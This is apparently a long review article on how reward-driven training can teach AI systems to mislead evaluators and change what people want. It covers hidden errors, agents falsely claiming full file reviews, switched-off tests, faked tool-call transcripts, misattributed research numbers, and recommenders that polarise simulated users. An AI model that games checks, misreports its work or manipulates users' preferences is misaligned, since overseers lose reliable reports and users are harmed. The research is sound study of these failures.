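Lang and colleagues tested these predictions on a simulated evaluator whose choices follow the model exactly. They trained a reward model on all 28 pairs of distinct event sequences and computed the best policy for that reward model, repeating this ten times for each setting. In every setting, all ten runs gave the same policy. The penalties for hiding errors in the CUDA task and for the long log in the NumPy task were always 1.

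| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's reading of a silent log | Policy RLHF selected | Average overestimation | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Install, hide errors | 1.5 | Deceptive inflation |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Install, show errors | 0 | Overjustification |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Skip NumPy | 4.5 | Both |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Install with long log | 0 | Overjustification |

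Standard RLHF missed the truly best policy in all four settings, but the researchers chose these settings to illustrate the failures, so the result doesn't show how common they are. The "both" in the NumPy row is also partly an artefact of the definitions. An agent that skips the installation justifies nothing, but it meets the formal test for overjustification because it never has a quiet success for the evaluator to underrate.

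The researchers also varied the penalty and the evaluator's belief across a grid of values, keeping the chance of success at 50%. In the CUDA task, the selected policy switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy task, the results matched the theory except in four cases, where the theory predicted skipping the installation but RLHF selected the long log. These experiments, which involved no human raters or language models, confirm that the algebra describes what the algorithm does for this kind of evaluator.

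The result should apply beyond RLHF. Lang and colleagues extend it to direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The core of the proof applies to any two policies where one looks better but is worse, however someone chooses between them, so a company that tried several agents and kept the one with the most impressive logs would face the same trade-off.

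### What the model leaves out

The evaluator in the model has a fixed reward function and no inner state, such as a mood, that could change over time. In the approval formula, θ is constant, so any gap between approval and the value of the work has to come from the evaluator's beliefs. The model shows that training can reward a false picture even when the evaluator's preferences can't change, but it can't show whether an agent that could influence both beliefs and preferences would gain more by changing preferences.

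Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about its consequences. This holds even if the evaluator observes nothing, because the evaluator can work out how well the policy does on average. In the 50% CUDA example, an evaluator who knew that the agent always hid its failures would read every silent log as a failure. The evaluator would then value hiding at 3, its true value, and prefer the visible installation at 3.5.

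But this evaluator interprets the same log differently depending on which agent produced it. If the agent always stops at the drivers, a silent log conceals no failure. Someone rating the output of a half-trained system doesn't know how the agent behaves, and being right on average isn't enough to prevent hiding. Suppose half of the silent logs in the early training data conceal failures, and the evaluator correctly puts q at 0.5. That is still below 5/6, so training pushes the agent towards hiding, which then makes the evaluator's belief wrong. Emmons told Filan that the researchers had considered an evaluator who chooses how to interpret observations strategically, to steer training towards a better outcome. They have also proposed modelling the evaluator's belief during training.

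In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) consider it unrealistic that people form probabilities over entire sequences of states. They suppose instead that people judge higher-level features of the work, such as whether a proof is correct. This also covers evaluators who see everything and still get it wrong. For example, a person can read every line of a proof and miss the mistake, and better logs wouldn't help them find it.

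*RLHS* (2025) objects that the model counts the user's welfare only during the interaction. In the CUDA example, a hidden failure carries a penalty of 5 + r whatever the user does next. In practice, someone who believes the installation is fine may spend a week on work that depends on it.

In Lang and colleagues' theorem, the evaluator's observations depend only on the state of the environment, never directly on the agent's actions. They give the example of an AI system that manages someone's assets and assures them that the assets are growing when they aren't, and they deliberately leave such assurances out. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover an agent's own account of its work, which is often the first thing a user reads. The arithmetic should still hold if the theorem is extended to include such accounts, since it needs only a true value and an apparent value for each course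 of events. Li and colleagues already define observations over the agent's actions as well as the states. Specifying B is harder, because how much an evaluator believes a report depends on how honest they think the agent is.

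## How often do AI systems give evaluators a false picture?

Lang and colleagues derived deceptive inflation for a simulated evaluator. Researchers have also seen it with human evaluators, first by accident and then in a controlled experiment.

### Two earlier cases

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better attempt, and the hand learned from their choices. In some runs, it learned to hover between the camera and its target, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The evaluators watched from a single viewpoint and couldn't judge depth. The researchers fixed this by adding lines that made depth easier to see.

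Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF has the same effect on language models. They used two small models, now several generations old. One read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question or ten for each program, could run their own tests on the programs, and earned more for correct judgments.

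For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programs, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

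| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' answers and programs were hardly more correct than before. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They missed invented or cherry-picked evidence, and arguments that were consistent but untrue. The trained programming model made fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and its code was harder to read. Some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

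The experiment compares each model before and after training, so it is good evidence that training on approval can make errors more convincing. The exact rates are less informative, because three minutes is very little time to judge a 5,000-token passage and the programming reward had a built-in blind spot, though it was modelled on the evaluators' own habits.

### Agents' reports on their own work

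Evaluators now often judge long tasks by reading an agent's final report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, checked such reports against records of what the agents did. They asked twelve models to review collections of 100 to 519 files, such as source code, mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog, and to explain how they had scoped the review. A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to that file.

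In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In those runs, it falsely claimed to have read everything 52.8% of the time, didn't mention the gap 27.5% of the time, and admitted it 19.6% of the time. About 55% of all runs produced a misleading report. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported reading all 240 in full.

The eight proprietary models misled in different ways:

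| Model | Incomplete runs | False claim of full review | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
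| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |

The percentages in the last three columns are shares of the incomplete runs. The share with misleading reports, which combines false claims and unmentioned gaps, ranges from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

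These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. The researchers made the collections large partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

The figure is lower for everyday programming. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. In 162 of them (37%), they found at least one claim about the work that the session's records contradicted or didn't support, and 100 reports had two or more. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, since the researchers counted any claim that went beyond the evidence. The sessions come from developers who work in public repositories and chose to share their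 logs, so the figure may not apply to company code.

AI agents also write research papers, and *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines the numbers in them. The papers came from a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted fifteen open research problems. An AI judge had failed 114 of the 135 papers on research integrity. The researchers checked a sample of 211 reported results by hand and found that 158 matched the right source in the agent's files. Among the 53 that did not, 47 were misattributed, meaning that they appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other 6 had no source. After adjustment for how the sample was drawn, misattributed numbers made up an estimated 81% of the unsupported ones. One paper, for example, credited its proposed method with a score that the baseline method had earned.

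Users' complaints show a similar problem but can't show how common it is. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and extracted 6,623 accounts of agents carrying out delegated work in ways their users hadn't expected. Misrepresentation made up 17.3% of these, and in most of those cases the agent reported actions it hadn't taken. The researchers then described each type of failure to some of 73 experienced users and asked whether they had encountered it. Their answers were unrelated to how often each type appeared on Reddit. Users also expected the types they rated most severe to be the hardest to notice, so complaints may miss some of the worst cases.

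### Tampering, false statements and omissions

Sensor tampering is the rarest of the three in these studies. Mittal and colleagues classified 1.9% of the Reddit accounts as cases where an agent appeared to succeed without doing what the user wanted, and only some of those involve tampering. In one, an agent that was supposed to make failing tests pass switched them off. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' benchmark, the judge's checks for hard-coded results failed about 1% of the time, compared with 52% for checks that the paper matched the code.

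Tampering was more frequent in one extreme case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It found that agents expecting the scorer to inspect their transcripts had tested ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%) showed clear signs of faked tool calls (the records of commands an agent runs). All of these agents were trying to game the same evaluation, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary work. The low figures elsewhere are also uncertain, because successful tampering removes the evidence that a user or judge would need to report it.

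In every study that counted more than one kind of false picture, false statements were the most common. They rarely describe work that is entirely made up. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Only 13 misreported which actions the agent had taken or what those actions changed, while 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository. Another tested a plugin against a mock version of the program it was for, then assured the user that it would start normally, but it froze on the user's next attempt.

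Omissions are harder to count. Yang and colleagues judged only the claims in each report, so their 37% does not include reports that left out a failure but made no overstated claims. Smyth and colleagues could count omissions because they knew which files each agent should have read. In one run, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but the agent had read only 136 of them and did not say so.

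AI agents have also reported research results selectively. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a 2026 case study by Owen at the research organisation Epoch AI. Agents in the study did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they knew about it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after Owen removed the selection that the task's rules did not allow.

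### Error or incentive?

An agent can give a false picture without seeking approval, and some of the false statements in these studies gained the agent nothing. One coding agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14. Another told its user that it couldn't send email, though it had a working connection to Gmail. A research agent reported 1.57 as a multiplier, but the matching number in its files was how many seconds a step had taken.

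Smyth and colleagues found a likely source of such errors when they gave a model one proof with a faulty step and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and described the version it expected to see.

Delegation is another source of misleading reports. In a separate experiment with six models, requiring agents to hand parts of the review to subagents cut the number of incomplete runs from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete runs that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. An agent that relies on a subagent's summary may unintentionally repeat a false claim.

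Alfaqeeh and colleagues lean towards error as the explanation for the misattributed numbers they found. They compare them with the mostly inadvertent mistakes that human researchers make in reporting statistics, and recommend better record-keeping. This is plausible, but some of the discrepancies they describe make the work look better than it was. One paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions of an experiment that the agent had run nine times. Careless mistakes should make the work look worse about as often as they make it look better. The researchers sorted the wrong numbers only by where they came from, so their results don't show whether this was the case.

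The same comparison would be hard to make with Yang and colleagues' withdrawn claims. Most of them overstate success, but the collection includes only claims that users challenged, and users have little reason to challenge an agent for understating its success.

The review experiment offers better evidence against simple miscounting. Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. An agent that has opened 219 of 221 files could easily believe it has opened them all, but one that has opened only a handful should not make that mistake. The agents had access to records of what they had opened when they wrote their reports, and the admissions show that agents can describe a gap accurately.

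Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways that training could produce this. Evaluators who see only the report may give a lower score to an agent that admits a gap, so that training penalises honesty. Or the training tasks may have been easy enough that agents always finished them, in which case training never distinguished finishing the work from saying it was finished. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

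A more direct test would vary what the evaluator can check. Suppose an agent has opened 136 of 221 files. Researchers could make two copies of the session at that point and ask each for a final report. They would tell both copies that the system keeps a list of opened files, but tell only one that the user will see it. Honest miscounts should be equally common in both. If false claims are common when the agent hasn't been told the user will see the list and rare when it has, the agent is fitting its report to what the evaluator can check. Researchers would copy the session after the work is done because an agent that expected a check might read more files. They would mention the list to both copies because the reminder alone could prompt a recount.

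The Hugging Face incident is suggestive because the agents that tested ways of tampering with their transcripts expected the scorer to read them, but there was no comparison group of agents that expected the transcripts to stay private. Developers also test for misreporting. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing, include scores for false claims of completion by its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. Even a precise rate of false claims can't show whether the claims come from error or incentive unless the tests also vary what the evaluator sees.

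Even a well-run test could miss the influence of training. If training has rewarded an agent for long enough for saying that its work is complete, the agent may say so out of habit, whether or not anyone can check. Its reports would then be the same in both conditions, as they would be if it were merely careless. Past approval would still explain the habitual reports, even though the agent would not be writing them to win approval.

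Researchers can detect such a habit only by varying the training. Wen and colleagues did this by comparing models before and after RLHF. Yang and colleagues cite another example, Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learned to predict what an agent's tools would return. The model began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

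OpenAI has given a similar explanation for its o3 model, which made false claims about its own actions. Smyth and colleagues report that the company blamed graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful, and that it reduced the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. This supports the view that incentives were a cause of the false claims, at least for o3. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, yet they still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The new training may not have carried over to reviews that are possible but tedious, or the misleading reports may have a different cause.

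## When does it pay an AI system to change what people want?

An agent that deletes log lines gets its higher score the same night. Changing what someone wants usually takes longer, and the person may dislike the attempt, so the agent may have to accept low scores before it gets higher ones. Whether training rewards this depends on whose preferences the scores reflect and how many future scores count. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model that includes both factors.

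### A decision process in which the person can change

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and one fixed reward function scores the move. A Dynamic Reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) adds the person who does the scoring. It has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world, s.
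- Θ is the set of possible states of the person, θ.
- A is the set of actions, a.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in state θ gives to that step.

People in different states can score the same step differently, so the model doesn't determine which behaviour is best until someone decides whose scores to add up.

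The main example is the man whom an AI system turns into a conspiracy theorist. At each step the system either shows the man, Bob, conspiracy theories, which converts him, or does nothing, which leaves him with his natural views or returns him to them. Bob's scores depend on which views he holds:

| What the AI system does | Score from Bob with his natural views | Score from Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
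|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +10 | −100 |
| Shows conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |

Suppose Bob scores each step by what he wants at that moment. The first conspiracy theory gets −100, because what he wants hasn't changed yet, and each later one gets +100.

| Running total after | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories at every step | −100 | 0 | +100 | +200 |
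| Nothing at every step | +10 | +20 | +30 | +40 |

Influence pays from the third step. A system that looks only two steps ahead would leave Bob alone.

Bob's conversion is at least partly a change of belief, so good evidence against the theories might undo it. In this model, θ includes such beliefs.

To say that the system influenced Bob, one has to know how he would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare each policy π with an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the system always does nothing. The policy influences the person if

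P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π_noop)

where the sequence is the person's state at each step. This is the no-AI baseline, and it can give a different answer from a comparison with the person's original preferences. Suppose the pipeline manager gave a faulty run 2 in January and gives it 9 in June, but would have drifted to 5 anyway after six months in the job. Compared with January, the manager's standards have fallen by 7 points. Compared with the baseline, the agent accounts for only 4 of them.

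Under this definition, a system also influences a person when it stops them from changing as they otherwise would have. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person, even if the influence is a side effect that does not raise the reward. This is broader than Everitt and colleagues' notion of an instrumental goal, which requires the change in the person to raise the reward.

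The baseline is hard to define for a system that always has to act, such as a news feed, which has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Whose preferences does training count?

Training methods don't usually specify which version of a person should do the scoring, but how they collect feedback determines it. The table shows the value of Bob's three steps under three choices of scorer, if he starts with his natural views.

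| Who scores all the steps | Training it resembles | Conspiracy theories at every step | Nothing at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step (real-time reward) | A recommender that learns from clicks by reinforcement learning | +100 | +30 |
| Bob as he is at the end (final reward) | Standard RLHF | +300 | +30 |
| Bob as he was at the start (initial reward) | A fixed reward model, used over a long interaction | −300 | +30 |

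A click reflects the user's preferences at the moment they click, so a recommender that maximises total clicks is maximising real-time reward. In RLHF, a rater judges an answer after reading all of it, and by then the answer may have affected the rater. This resembles final reward, which gives a system the most freedom to influence people because Bob's original objections no longer count. Under final reward, even with only one step, converting Bob yields a reward of 100, compared with 10 for not converting him.

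The match with RLHF depends on treating each token as a step. If a step is a whole answer, standard RLHF resembles a myopic objective, which maximises only the next score. All these correspondences rest on idealised assumptions, such as that the system can tell what state a person is in and that people change in similar ways. In practice, a reward model blends many people's judgments from many moments, and Carroll and colleagues think this blend is unlikely to strike the right balance between a person's past and future preferences.

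Real-time reward can favour influence that no version of the person wants. In another of their examples, a person gives 5 when the system does nothing and 0 when it exerts influence. Once influenced, the person scores everything more generously, giving 25 for nothing and 20 for influence. Both versions of the person prefer the system to do nothing. Yet over three steps, doing nothing earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while exerting influence twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A defender of real-time reward could reply that the person really is more satisfied, but this assumes that 20 points from one version of a person can be compared with 5 from another, which philosophers and economists dispute.

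### Fixed preferences can still lead to influence

An obvious response is to score the system by what people want at the start and ignore any later change. The system then has no reason to make people easier to please. This works with Bob, provided he starts with his natural views.

If the user is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences, the system earns the most reward by continuing to show him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest on his own, the system would gain reward by converting him back, because the reward model still contains his old preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Updating the reward model periodically may not help, since a user whom the system has kept interested in conspiracy theories will ask for more of them. In their more ordinary example, Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot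 learns his preferences. The chatbot may go on to encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them.

A system that tries to satisfy a person's fixed preferences can also push the person away from them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it until his AI assistant motivates him. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores each further step −10. A life of poetry still scores highly under his original preferences, so the assistant keeps encouraging him.

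The assistant didn't need him to dislike poetry, and it got no reward for his new preferences. His preferences changed as a by-product of giving him what he originally asked for. A system can still change people after developers remove the reward for doing so. Some of the objectives that researchers have designed to avoid influence also fail in this example.

### How far ahead does training look?

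The optimisation horizon, H, is the number of future steps whose rewards count when training judges an action. For Bob, a horizon of three was enough to make influence worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result, Theorem 1, for a finite DR-MDP with these features:

- The person has two possible states, one original and one influenced.
- Each action has a certain outcome.
- The system can reach a point where a particular action changes the person, and the change is permanent.

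Let r̄₀ be the highest long-run average real-time reward per step that the system can earn without changing the person, and let r̄₁ be the long-run average that some policy earns after changing them. The theorem is that if r̄₁ > r̄₀ and the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the person.

Changing what people want can increase an AI system's total reward because the system gives up reward once and benefits at every later step. If it loses C in reward by making the change and then gains g per step, it breaks even after C/g steps. For any positive g, the change is worthwhile over a long enough horizon. The theorem doesn't establish how long that horizon must be, or whether a system would learn the strategy in a real training run.

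The pipeline agent shows how this plays out beside the other ways of winning approval. When repairs succeed seven times in ten, trying to fix the errors averages about 7.0 a night. Suppose the agent instead leaves the errors visible and argues with the manager for three nights, scoring 2 each night, after which the manager gives every faulty run 9. The agent's total overtakes that of honest repair on the eleventh night. (Repairs succeed at random, which the theorem doesn't allow, but the averages behave in the same way.)

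If the manager never checks the records, hiding the log lines scores 9.2 from the first night, and persuasion never catches up. If the manager inspects the records on one night in ten and gives a 2 after finding hidden errors, hiding averages 0.9 × 9.2 + 0.1 × 2, or about 8.5. Persuasion then overtakes it on the forty-first night, or sooner if the manager also stops trusting quiet logs. In this example, changing the manager's preferences is the best strategy only if hiding is risky and the agent's training counts several weeks of scores.

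It might seem safest to keep the horizon short, and researchers have recommended this. But others have given examples where short horizons cause influence, and Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon:

- **It makes more kinds of influence possible.** If changing someone takes 20 steps, a system with a horizon of 10 can't carry out the plan during training.
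- **It gives influence time to pay for itself.** Bob's conversion loses at two steps and wins at three.
- **It exposes delayed costs.** Some influence raises scores now and lowers them later, and only a system with a long enough horizon has a reason to avoid it.

Clickbait is the standard example of a choice with delayed drawbacks. A misleading headline gets a click today, but the user becomes disillusioned with the recommendations and less likely to click in future. A recommender that plans only one step ahead should therefore choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon should choose real news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon might also make it worthwhile for the system to encourage addictive use, which a one-step system could not plan to do.

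The effects can also combine. In one constructed example, the first two steps of influence score −10 each. The influenced person then scores the third step 9, and each later step one point less than the step before. Doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer could therefore create the incentive either by lengthening the horizon from 5 steps to 10 or by shortening it from 20 to 10.

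### Horizons that are longer than they look

Developers may not know their system's horizon. In 2016, YouTube chose each video to maximise the predicted watch time for the whole session. The system optimised only one recommendation at a time, but a session's watch time also depends on the videos that come later. When developers keep retraining such a predictor on the sessions it produces, each round improves the policy a little. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate enough predictions, this retraining converges on the policy that full reinforcement learning would find. They add that real predictions are noisy and users' circumstances keep changing, so it is unknown how close actual recommenders come to that policy.

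Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a similar problem can come from the way developers select among systems. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. For example, a recommender that has to predict clicks can do better by getting better at prediction or by making its users more predictable. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner wouldn't learn the behaviour more often than by chance, however much capacity and training it had.

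They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its reward now and raises it in the next round. They set the agent to maximise only its present reward, so it should always defect. They then added population-based training, which trains several copies in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This often led to cooperation, although the reward function was the same as before. Copies that cooperate collect more reward by the time they are compared, so the selection favours reward over several rounds even though each agent is set to maximise only its present reward. Even without this selection, Q-learning (a standard algorithm that learns the long-run value of each action) sometimes failed the test.

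In a simulated news recommender, population-based training also made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so they found only that selection among learners can increase it. A company that tries several recommenders and keeps the one with the best engagement after three months is selecting in much the same way, even if each recommender was trained only to get the next click.

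Their simulation also separates two ways a recommender can raise average approval. The recommender can change what its users are interested in, or it can drive away users who are hard to please, which raises the average even if nobody's preferences change. For example, inflammatory content may attract people with extreme views and repel moderates.

### One-off raters and long-term users

When a rater compares two answers and moves on, a model has little opportunity to benefit from a lasting change in the rater's preferences. RLHF can reward flattery or an authoritative tone if it works by the time the rater finishes reading. But if an answer also makes the rater easier to please next week, training gives it no credit for the higher scores that follow. Those scores go to the answers the rater reads then, possibly from a different model. The model also has no live rater to influence during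 the reinforcement learning stage, because it writes for a reward model whose preferences stay fixed. The reward model can reward tricks that worked on raters within a single answer, but not a plan that raises scores only after the rater has changed.

When someone uses the same assistant for months, its earlier answers may change what they want, and so how they rate later ones. Training can reward the earlier answers for this effect if its objective covers the whole interaction. Carroll and colleagues describe two such objectives. If the user rates every turn and training maximises the total, the objective resembles real-time reward. If the user gives one rating at the end, it resembles final reward.

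Long contact alone doesn't create this incentive. An assistant trained only on single answers may still change the people who talk to it every day, as a side effect of habits that earned approval in training. The effect on users could be as large as if the incentive existed, but the length of contact wouldn't change what the training rewards.

### User tampering in a simulated news feed

Recommenders have both the long contact and, when developers train them by reinforcement learning, the long horizon. Kasirzadeh and Evans studied whether such a system would learn to change its users. They start with two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, and the other saw friends in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but only the first is likely to click on an article about federal politics. A causal diagram therefore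 needs a variable for interests that the recommender can't observe, and it then contains two kinds of path to the reward:

- Recommendation → clicks → reward
- Recommendation → hidden interests → later clicks → reward

A recommender could seek reward by matching users' existing interests, as its designers intended, or by changing those interests, which is user tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering learnable if the recommender can raise its expected reward by affecting the user's hidden interests. A recommender exploits it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

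The test for exploitation compares the system with how it would have turned out if people couldn't be influenced, whereas the no-AI baseline compares the person with how they would have turned out without the system. A recommender that changes its users by accident fails the no-AI test but can pass the test for exploitation.

Their simulation has a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns 1 for every click. Five types of user differ in how likely they are to click on each source:

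| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Seeing a post from the opposing side makes a left-wing or right-wing user more likely, on average, to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Centrists don't change. The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, then observed it for 10,000 episodes with each type of user.

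The system tampered with every type of user except centrists. It showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the episode, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, though they rarely clicked on them. In the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which they were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed centrists what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with types of user that were not in its training.

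A rough calculation shows why the middle phase can increase total clicks. Each right-wing post shown to a strong-left user loses the system about 0.3 expected clicks, since the user clicks on 10% of them rather than 40%. If seven such posts raised the user's click rate to the 75% limit, the system would lose about 2 clicks on those posts and gain about 5 over the last 15 recommendations.

It is less clear how much the recommender gained. A crude alternative that recommended at random for ten steps, then stuck with the source that had done best, achieved a similar total. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept converging on tampering even though a policy without it did about as well. But the alternative also causes some polarisation, since its random phase shows each partisan user about three posts from the opposing side. A cleaner comparison would be to retrain the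 same recommender with the polarisation effect switched off, as their definition of exploitation suggests.

They chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably approaches the best policy in a small problem like this one. Commercial recommenders use neural networks on far larger problems and may never find such a strategy. The researchers also built the polarisation effect into the simulation, drawing on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation. Their result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can exploit such an effect when it exists and is easy to find. A real recommender would have to distinguish it from everything else that affects clicks, while users' interests also change for other reasons.

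## Have AI systems changed what real people want?

Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender could gain clicks by polarising its users because the researchers had built that effect into the simulation. To show that a real system changes people in the same way, researchers would need evidence for three claims that people often run together:

- **Exposure:** contact with the system changes people.
- **Reward:** the changed people give higher scores than they otherwise would, so training favours the outputs that changed them.
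- **Selection:** the system produces those outputs because they change people, and would produce others if they had no such effect.

Suppose a news feed shows angry posts because they get clicks, and a year later its users are angrier than a randomly chosen control group. That is evidence of exposure. If the angrier users also click more than the control group, that is evidence of reward. Neither result establishes selection, because the feed may rank posts only by their chance of a click today, and would have shown the same posts to people whose tempers never changed. Randomising people can therefore establish exposure, and also reward if the researchers measure later scores, but testing selection requires varying the system's training.

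Most of the experiments measure opinions, feelings or intentions, and any of these can shift because someone has a new belief. Even a clear shift in them may therefore not be a change in what people want.

### Social media feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds. This substantially changed the political content those users saw and lowered their engagement, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests this may be because switching an algorithm off does not undo its earlier effects. People who had followed accounts it recommended would still see them in a chronological feed.

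Gauthier and colleagues tested this on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off. The effects are in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.12 would move someone in the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

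| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
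| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

This is good evidence of exposure, though the effects are small and seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents. The two groups had also chosen their original feeds, so differences between the groups may partly explain the contrast between switching on and switching off.

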